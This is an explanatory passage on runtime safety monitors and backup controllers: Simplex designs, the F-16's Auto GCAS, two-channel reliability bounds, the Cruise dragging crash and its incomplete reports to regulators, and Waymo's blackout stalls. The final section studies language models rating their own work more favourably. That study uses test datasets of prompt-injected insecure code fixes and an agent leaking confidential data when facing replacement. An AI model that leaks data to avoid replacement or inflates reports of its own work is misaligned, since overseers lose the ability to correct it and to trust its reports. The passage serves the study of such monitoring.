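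The switching rule depends on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. It is recoverable if the backup controller, taking over at that point, is guaranteed to keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch while the state is still recoverable, because it would be too late once a constraint is broken.

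Suppose the substation robot has a top speed of v = 1 metre a second, its backup controller brakes at a = 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the distance ahead every Δt = 0.1 seconds. The robot needs v²/(2a) = 0.25 metres to stop and can cover another vΔt = 0.1 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch to the backup if an obstacle is within 0.35 metres. The complex controller can stay uncertified because this calculation doesn't depend on how it works. The calculation does assume that the brakes perform as specified, and if wear halves the deceleration, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop and the monitor switches too late.

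Engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance, or the system can simulate the backup's manoeuvre repeatedly during operation. A region of these states calculated in advance is quick to check but must allow for the worst conditions, so it tends to be too cautious. Simulation uses the current conditions but takes computing power, and its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two approaches. Engineers analyse several backup controllers beforehand, and the robot uses the results to construct a safe region for its current situation. The method kept the robot safe in simulation, but the physical robot needed extra margins because the model left out some of the robot's real behaviour.

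Zheng and colleagues propose the same design for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, with a verified controller ready to take over from the learned one.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance

The F-16 fighter has carried a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. The "complex controller" it monitors is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness and fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

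Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now and compares it with a terrain map that has a safety buffer added. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a single fixed manoeuvre beforehand, and that pilots trust this one partly because it matches their training.

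In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over around the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by the system between its introduction and July 2020. According to Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives*, the system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one 2020 save and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

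The system saved ten aircraft in just under six years, or about 1.7 a year, compared with 2.6 accidents a year in the earlier period. This suggests that it prevents a large share of these crashes, but the comparison doesn't give a success rate, because the count of saves excludes any crashes the system failed to prevent and the amount of flying may have changed. The aircraft also had human pilots, so the record supports the monitor's design more than its use with learned software.

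A false alarm makes the aircraft pull up suddenly when nothing is wrong. One pilot told researchers that a single such event would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. Pilots can interrupt a manoeuvre, turn the system off or choose smaller buffers for low flying.

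To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Under the resulting criterion, an activation does not count as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have reacted. A lift door needs a different balance, because missing a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening the door needlessly.

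Auto GCAS also locks itself out when a system it depends on fails. With a faulty navigation unit, for instance, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The lock-out prevents this but also removes the protection, so if the same failure has misled the pilot, Auto GCAS won't correct the pilot's error.

### A channel that may be perfect

It is hard to calculate how much a second channel adds, because experiments have shown that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult demands (occasions on which the system has to act). If two complex programs each fail on one demand in 1,000, we therefore cannot assume that both fail together on only one in a million.

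*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a way round this when the second channel is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no fault that could cause a critical failure. The idea came from the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, in which either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. The secondary channel was hard-wired and much simpler.

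Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, so it never fails if B is perfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does.
3. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
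4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. Once p_A is known, that fact gives no further information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

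In a Simplex design, channel B must include the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, because a flaw in any of them can defeat the protection. A formal proof does not guarantee that channel B is perfect, because the specification may be wrong.

### Doubts that both channels share

The multiplication works if p_A and p_B are known. In practice, assessors have to estimate them, and the same mistake can affect both estimates. For example, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the engineers misunderstood which situations are dangerous:

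| Requirements | Probability | A fails on a demand | B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.00025% |
| Misunderstood | 1% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Average | | 0.1% | 1% | 0.025% |

The average estimates are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the products is about one failure in 4,000 demands, 25 times the earlier bound. Nearly all of that average comes from the unlikely case in which both estimates are badly wrong. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also treat this link between an assessor's doubts as a problem that the product bound does not solve.

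Littlewood and Rushby put the shared doubts into a separate term, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. The bound becomes approximately C + P_A × P_B, where the capital letters are the assessors' estimates. They suggest C = 10⁻⁵, the recommended limit for claims about common-cause failure in Britain's civil nuclear industry. The total is then 2 × 10⁻⁵, and even a perfect second channel would only reduce it to 10⁻⁵, because C would remain.

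Another method does not assume that the doubts are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This bound is much lower than the other two, but the doubt about it is greater, at up to 15 per cent.

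A shared sensor also adds to the bound. If it gives both channels misleading data on one demand in 10,000, the bound rises from 10⁻⁵ to 11 × 10⁻⁵. Even with a perfect monitor, the bound would still be 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Rushby cite the 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which involved a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. Airbus uses diverse software for flight control, but this algorithm had no diverse backup.

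The monitor and the controller may also share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the backup or the decision module can leave the system unsafe. A second copy of the same software would not help, because it would contain the same fault. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising teams of AI agents in engineering, reports that such shared software faults are the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

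A monitor can also lose its independence when designers try to avoid false alarms. The Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 had a separate computer that measured fuel levels and could warn when they were low. But the aircraft's warning system used that computer's warning only if both main fuel computers had failed, and one of them still counted as working. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to prevent false alarms, since the main computers had more sensor data. The investigators recommended letting the separate computer trigger the warning at any time.

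The designers had some reason to worry, because every extra channel that can intervene adds false alarms. A reactor rarely needs to be shut down, but a faulty channel can trigger a needless shutdown at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count the losses from these shutdowns separately from the failures the second channel prevents.

### When a takeover prevents recovery

Needless interventions raise mission risk, so stopping more often is not a good way to make a system look safer. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that use learned models to predict the results of their actions, recommends reporting false alarms, task success and successful recoveries together.

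The conflict is especially sharp when a controller is adapting to a fault. Suppose one of a spacecraft's actuators starts pushing in the wrong direction. The controller's corrections then make the error worse until it identifies the fault and reverses its commands. In the meantime, the spacecraft may turn beyond its safe limits. If the monitor trips immediately and keeps control, it prevents the controller from recovering.

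Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, studied this problem in a simulated spacecraft with a learned controller that infers actuator faults during flight. Within the range of faults covered in training, the controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of those that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4 per cent of those that changed its strength. However, a monitor could suppress even this controller by latching the spacecraft into a safe-hold mode.

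A conventional controller that did not account for the faults did not recover from any of them. A simple backup designed for a fault-free spacecraft may therefore be useless after the fault that triggers the switch, and the same applies to damaged aircraft. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers using a conventional controller for an undamaged aircraft and an adaptive one after damage, but thinks an automatic switch between them would be impossible to certify. He prefers Simplex, in which a certified controller provides a protective envelope and the adaptive one operates inside it. That envelope still has to be valid for the damaged aircraft.

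### Deadlines for recovery

Shojaei proposes giving the controller a deadline. The monitor lets it adapt until then and intervenes if it has not recovered. The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of past results to put a limit on the next one. Paoletti (2025), in *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, motivates the method with medical scans, where a doctor needs to know which diagnoses can be ruled out as well as which is most likely. For the spacecraft, the method limits how long a recovery should take.

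With 99 calibration runs and a target of 95 per cent, for example, engineers would set the deadline as follows:

1. Introduce a random fault in each run and record the time to recovery. If the controller never recovers, record the time as infinite.
2. Sort the 99 times from shortest to longest.
3. Calculate the position of the threshold, (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.
4. Use the 95th shortest time as the deadline. If this is 40 seconds, the monitor waits 40 seconds.

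If a new run resembles the old ones, its recovery time is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. In 95 of those positions it is no longer than the deadline, so the chance of recovering in time is at least 95 per cent. This holds whatever the distribution of recovery times. However, the 95 per cent is an average over all the faults, and recovery from a fault that takes unusually long to diagnose may miss the deadline much more often.

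Shojaei reports that the deadline kept the controller 94.5 per cent autonomous while the monitor still caught failures to recover.

In the example, the method gives no finite deadline if five or more of the 99 runs never recover, because only four runs can come after the 95th. At a recovery rate of 94.4 per cent, this would happen in about two out of three sets of 99 runs. Engineers could lower the target or calibrate only on successful recoveries, but the second option would measure only how long a successful recovery takes, not how likely it is.

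The assumption that new runs resemble old ones, which statisticians call exchangeability, matters even more. When Shojaei tested a retrained controller on faults beyond the training range, it recovered from only 57 to 67 per cent of them. A deadline calibrated to hold 95 per cent of the time on familiar faults could not hold that often on these, because the controller would never recover from a third or more of them. Four times as much data from the familiar range made performance worse; the controller needed a wider variety of faults.

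Changing the controller can also invalidate the old runs. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this problem for a robot near a pedestrian. A new driving policy changes how the pedestrian behaves, which changes the safety distance and so requires another new policy. Similarly, engineers who retrain the spacecraft's controller would have to measure its recovery times again.

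Waiting until the deadline is also not always safe. A spacecraft far from other objects may be able to tumble for 40 seconds, but an F-16 in a dive cannot wait that long. The monitor should therefore intervene at the deadline or at the last moment when the backup can still recover the vehicle, whichever comes first.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) gives a mathematical basis for that second limit. Engineers certify only the recovery mode, and the robot can try other behaviour as long as it switches back to that mode while inside a certified region around a reference path. At the edge of the region, a distance r from the path, the recovery mode reduces the robot's distance from the path at a rate of γr, while disturbances increase it at a rate of at most d. Recovery works if γr is greater than d, and the robot eventually settles within about d/γ of the path. With γ = 2 per second,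 r = 0.5 metres and d = 0.4 metres a second, the distance initially shrinks by at least 0.6 metres a second and settles to 0.2 metres or less.

Some controllers have a proven limit on recovery time instead of a statistical one. In a simulation in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), a system under an adaptive controller started outside the safe set and returned in 0.53 seconds, within the proven limit of 2.32 seconds. Under a version of the controller with no margin for uncertainty, the system returned after 0.71 seconds but then left again. A monitor that checked only for the first return would have counted this as a success, so the definition of recovery has to include staying in the safe set afterwards.

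### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

The proofs behind a monitor and its backup also have assumptions that can fail in use. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose that a system estimate, while running, how likely these assumptions are to hold. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles, using learned software to interpret its sonar and steer. A formal proof shows that a model of the vehicle neither hits an obstacle nor loses the pipeline, under six assumptions. Which ones matter depends on whether the vehicle has detected an obstacle:

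| Assumption | No obstacle detected | Obstacle detected |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's state is one that the proof covers | Matters | Matters |
| The vehicle moves as the model predicts | Matters | Matters |
| The measured distance to the obstacle is accurate enough | Irrelevant | Matters |
| The measured position of the pipeline is accurate enough | Matters | Matters |
| The vehicle has not missed an obstacle | Matters | Irrelevant |
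| The vehicle has not detected an obstacle that isn't there | Irrelevant | Matters |

The table follows Ruchkin and colleagues' explanation rather than their published formula, which swaps the last two assumptions. When no obstacle is detected, a monitor built from that formula would check for false detections and ignore missed obstacles, which are the dangerous error.

Each assumption has its own monitor, which reports a level of confidence. These levels are hard to combine because assumptions can fail together. Murky water, for example, can both hide an obstacle and distort a distance measurement. If four assumptions each have a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 81 per cent if they are independent, but can be anywhere from 80 to 95 per cent depending on how they are linked. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to learn these links from data and simulations.

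The vehicle can be safe even when confidence in the proof is low, for example when the sonar image blurs far from any obstacle. Lee and Lin (2025), in *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, found that monitoring a safety requirement directly is less conservative than raising an alarm whenever conditions differ from the training data. But a direct monitor also needs accurate measurements. The vehicle cannot observe its true distance from an obstacle, so either kind of monitor may depend on the same sonar as the controller.

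Ruchkin and colleagues present a plan without test results, and they do not specify how the vehicle should respond when confidence falls. It could abandon the mission to avoid being lost, or switch to a backup as in Simplex. To choose well, it would have to identify why confidence fell. For example, if a strong current has made the vehicle's model inaccurate, a backup verified with the same model may be no safer.

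## A robotaxi that misjudged its own collision

A backup manoeuvre protects people only if the system uses it in the right situation. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled forward to get out of traffic, as it was designed to do after some collisions. She was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Most of the evidence comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. The filing contains a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what the company told officials. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two into one timeline. Cruise paid for both investigations and blacked out parts of Exponent's. Koopman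 advises readers to assume that both present the company as favorably as possible.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car needs a safe way to stop when it cannot or should not carry on. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. California's regulations define it as a low-risk state that the vehicle enters automatically when its driving system fails, or when a human driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. Depending on the circumstances, the car might brake where it is, pull over, or clear an intersection before stopping.

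Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition" in SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, is only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk does not have to be the lowest available, and safety is outside the standard's stated scope.

Cruise's cars also used these manoeuvres after collisions. The software chose one based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact came and how severe it seemed. One option was an emergency stop, which left the car where it was. For collisions it rated less severe, the software could choose an "outermost lane stop", which moved the car to the edge of the road. Moving over makes sense after a minor knock from another vehicle, because a car standing in traffic may be hit again, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car.

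### Before and after the impact

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the intersection against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the Cruise car's tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent. She landed in its lane 21.5 feet ahead, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that a braking command at that moment would just have avoided contact. The first command came about half a second later, when the software detected that something was occupying the space ahead. By then it could barely slow the car:

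| Time after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the software classes the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off again to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | The traction control system reacts as her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
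| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman replies that the car had earlier warnings. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for the two were also consistent with a collision, but the planning software did not consider how that collision might affect the car.

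### Three errors

The software was wrong about the type of collision, about the car's position on the road and about where the pedestrian was.

The collision software worked out where the car had been hit from the positions of nearby objects just before the impact. The car's lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

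The software was more cautious about what the car had hit than about where. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a person, so its failure to recognise the pedestrian did not affect the response. It could have been as cautious about location by assuming a frontal impact whenever it had tracked the object poorly. This car would then have stayed still, though more cars would also have stood in traffic after minor knocks. Another option is to report the uncertainty, as Ferrando and colleagues' monitor can do by returning "inconclusive".

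The second error was rejecting a valid stopping place. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, which already met the location requirement for the manoeuvre it had chosen, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for another spot. According to Exponent, the car would have stayed where it was if either the diagnosis or the map had been correct. Exponent treats the misdiagnosis as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. Koopman adds that maps will always contain errors and that a safe system has to tolerate them.

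The third error lasted longest. A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. It also did not treat a person who vanished just before a bump as still nearby. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it.

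Two of these errors were a common-cause failure. Because the system tracked the pedestrian poorly, it misidentified the type of collision and failed to locate the pedestrian under the car.

The car's response also depended on a more detailed diagnosis than the situation required. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. That driver would not have needed to know which side of the car was hit. Koopman would have had the car wait for Cruise's remote staff, who connected by video and audio within about five seconds of the impact. By then the car had been moving again for up to three seconds. He suspects that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis had led the designers to favour clearing the road quickly.

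### The alarm that stopped the car

One check that did work was the continuous monitoring by Cruise's cars of their own hardware and software for malfunctions. The cars ranked any loss of driving ability on a five-step scale of "degraded states". While the car was dragging the pedestrian, its left rear wheel rotated at a different speed from the others. The difference built up until the car entered a degraded state and stopped.

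The software detected abnormal motion and responded to it as a wheel malfunction. The wheel was not faulty, and the software never identified a person as the actual cause.

This may have prevented a much longer drag. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could otherwise have driven up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a place to pull over. That is the limit of the search, and this car would not necessarily have gone that far.

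Because the software had not identified the cause, nothing prompted it to stop quickly either. Exponent describes the final stop as immediate, but Koopman reads Cruise's definition of the degraded state as calling for a gradual stop. The timings support him. The car took three seconds to stop from 7.7 mph or less, although it had taken only 1.78 seconds to stop from 18.6 mph.

### No fault found

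Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car had been good at detecting such problems. Early on the day of the crash, it had flagged its right front camera for recalibration, and technicians cleaned the sensors and completed the calibration tests before noon. The car was not in a degraded state when it hit the pedestrian that evening.

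A self-diagnosis that checks parts would therefore have passed this car before the collision and during most of the dragging. Koopman describes the problem as a "functional insufficiency", a term from the safety standard ISO 21448 for a design that is inadequate for the situation, so that a system can work as designed and still be unsafe. The Jackal robot that drove into a bag of stone chippings had a milder version of the same problem.

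To detect this kind of error, software has to check whether its conclusions are consistent with one another. Cruise's car had several clues that did not fit a simple side impact. A tracked pedestrian had disappeared nearby, something had occupied the space directly ahead, and the anti-lock brakes had reacted when the front wheel ran over her. The brake clue is weak by itself, because hard braking can also set off anti-lock brakes. But together the clues gave good grounds to doubt the diagnosis, and the safe response was to stay still.

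### What Cruise told officials

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting them. Staff told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian. The communications team did not know about the dragging when it drafted that line shortly after midnight.

At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise director worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved forward with the pedestrian underneath. He posted this in an internal channel with 77 employees. More than 100 employees knew before the company began briefing officials that morning, but the communications team kept giving reporters the old statement into the afternoon.

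Notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, show that Cruise's deputy general counsel considered the second movement the "biggest issue". Yet one of the team's prepared answers was that it had not identified a fault in the car's response. Exponent later reported no fault either, meaning no broken part or defective program. But a regulator who had not heard about the dragging could take the team's answer to mean that the car had behaved correctly.

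Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video from nine cameras and answer their questions, without pointing out the dragging itself. The results varied:

| Officials | Briefing on 3 October | How they got the full account |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video cut out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Most Cruise attendees say they played the full video, with glitches; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
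| CPUC | Cruise gave an account by telephone that left out the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October, after a formal request |
| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video played properly | An official asked about the second movement, and Cruise confirmed it |

When the video played without interruption at the city meeting, it was clear enough that two Cruise employees seeing it for the first time noticed at once that the car had moved again.

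At the DMV meeting, the closest Cruise may have come to mentioning the dragging was to say that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". Quinn Emanuel concluded that this would not have told the regulators that someone was trapped underneath. The phrase refers to the state the car was trying to reach and does not describe what happened on the way.

The CPUC call is also in dispute. Kong (2023), the CPUC analyst who took it, testifies in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* that Cruise's representative told her the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, and that he did not offer her the video. He told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered it, and internal messages from later that month support his account.

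NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports both omitted the dragging. A paralegal prepared both, and the deputy general counsel and communications director were responsible for approving the one-day report. Cruise included the dragging only in its 30-day report, after GM urged it to.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. It had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Smith judges the company's dealings with the press more severely. He argues that Cruise misled the public and that this became intentional at some point, because the company knowingly left a false impression uncorrected.

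### Suspension, recall and closure

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether its other cars could respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and because the company's omission had made their safety harder to assess. Like a manufacturer's self-declaration, a permit for driverless cars depends partly on what the operator reports about them, so an incomplete report weakens the outside check as well.

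The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams had raised the possibility of grounding the cars until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The company paused driverless operations on 26 October, two days after the suspension.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven a little over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between about 5 and 39 per cent, so a crash of this kind was not especially surprising for the fleet despite being rare per mile.

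The recall covered 950 units of the driving system. The remedy was an update to the collision detection software. Cruise said that with this update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The report does not mention the map error or describe a way to detect a person under the car. The update therefore corrects the response to this type of collision but may not help in other situations where the software loses track of someone.

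Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions in January 2024. By then its chief executive had left and it had cut about a quarter of its staff. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. That November, in a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Department of Justice, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. The admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and absorbed Cruise's technical work into its own driver-assistance programme.

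### When the cars asked for help

Cruise's car acted on its own diagnosis within a twentieth of a second of stopping. Two years later in the same city, cars from Cruise's competitor Waymo caused trouble because they waited for people to confirm their own diagnoses.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the choice. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

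According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told a city hearing that the cars had coped early in the outage, but that delays grew as the scale of the blackout combined with the cars' cautious approach to dark intersections. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and said that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand. The stoppages amount to about one for every four dark signals crossed, although ordinary traffic may have caused some of them.

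KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Waymo told the CPUC that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its summary of the city hearing, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) records that Waymo apologised and agreed with officials that robotaxi operators rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

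Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Requests that are reasonable for one car can overwhelm a fleet. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours and that each answer takes a minute. On average, fewer than two operators are busy. Now suppose that in a blackout each car requests help after every ten minutes of driving. Even with 50 operators, the average car waits about nine minutes for an answer, and half the fleet is standing still at any moment. The company therefore has to plan for more than the average number of requests, because one event can make all the cars uncertain at once.

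In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also suggests that a wider communications failure could have cut the cars off from remote staff completely. He adds that some stalled robotaxis blocked others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately. Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard of safety. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane until someone answers arguably does not qualify as level 4, the industry's category for cars that can reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

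Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began giving them information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces the number of requests to remote staff by leaving more decisions to the cars. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote staff had been correcting the cars' choices, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

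The two companies' mistakes suggest that a car should handle a dark traffic signal itself but wait for staff after hitting something it cannot identify. At a dark signal, the car has a familiar rule to follow, and waiting in the intersection creates a hazard. After such a collision, moving may do irreversible harm, so a short wait is worth the disruption. Few collisions happen at the same time, so requests for help after them are also much less likely to overload the staff.

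After Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July in 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, the DMV ordered the company to stop driving on California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", following encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

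## Language models that judge and report their own conduct

Waymo's cars waited for people to confirm their choices, and during the blackout there were too few people to answer. Developers who supervise coding agents face a milder form of this problem every day. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands. It may take hundreds of steps on one task, and developers rarely follow each of them. Many therefore have the model judge its own work.

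### Why agents rate their own actions

When an agent finishes a change to shared code, it submits a pull request, a proposal that somebody has to approve before the change is merged into the product. The agent may review its own pull request, and its rating can affect whether the change is merged. An agent that can send email or click links may also rate the risk of an action before taking it, so that other software can block the action if the rating is too high.

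Self-review takes little extra computation, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse the model's processing of the task and the files, whereas a reviewer in a new conversation has to read everything again. It is also easy to build, since it takes only one more question. But it relies on the assumption that a model judges its own action as well as it would judge the same action by someone else.

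Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested that assumption. They had models rate the same action in different parts of a conversation, which consists of alternating turns by a user and the model:

- In the **baseline**, the action appears in the user's turn of a new conversation, with nothing to suggest that the model produced it.
- In the **previous-turn** format, the action appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
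- In the **same-turn** format, the model produces the action and the rating in one response.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct in the second or third format than in the baseline. Khullar and colleagues looked for it in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5, with four main datasets:

| Dataset | Action | Rating |
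|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | A fix for a reported bug in a real software project | Correctness |
| Code risk | A fix made insecure by instructions planted in the project's files | Security risk, and whether to approve the fix |
| Computer use | A response to one of 200 prepared situations, such as a scam email | Risk |
| Office email | A leak of confidential information by an agent facing replacement | Risk |

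### What happened to the ratings

Each bug in the code correctness dataset comes with tests that a correct fix passes, so the ratings can be checked against an objective answer. Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good fixes from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fix that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen fix that fails. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

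For fixes that GPT-5 had written and then rated, the results were:

| Format | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

Khullar and colleagues found that when models rated their own fixes, the ratings rose more for faulty fixes, which the self-check is meant to catch, than for correct ones. This uneven increase explains the drop in AUROC. Adding one point to every rating would keep each pair in the same order and leave the AUROC unchanged. Suppose instead that a correct fix gets 8 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and a faulty one gets 5. If self-rating adds one point to the first and four to the second, both get 9, and the reviewer can no longer tell them apart.

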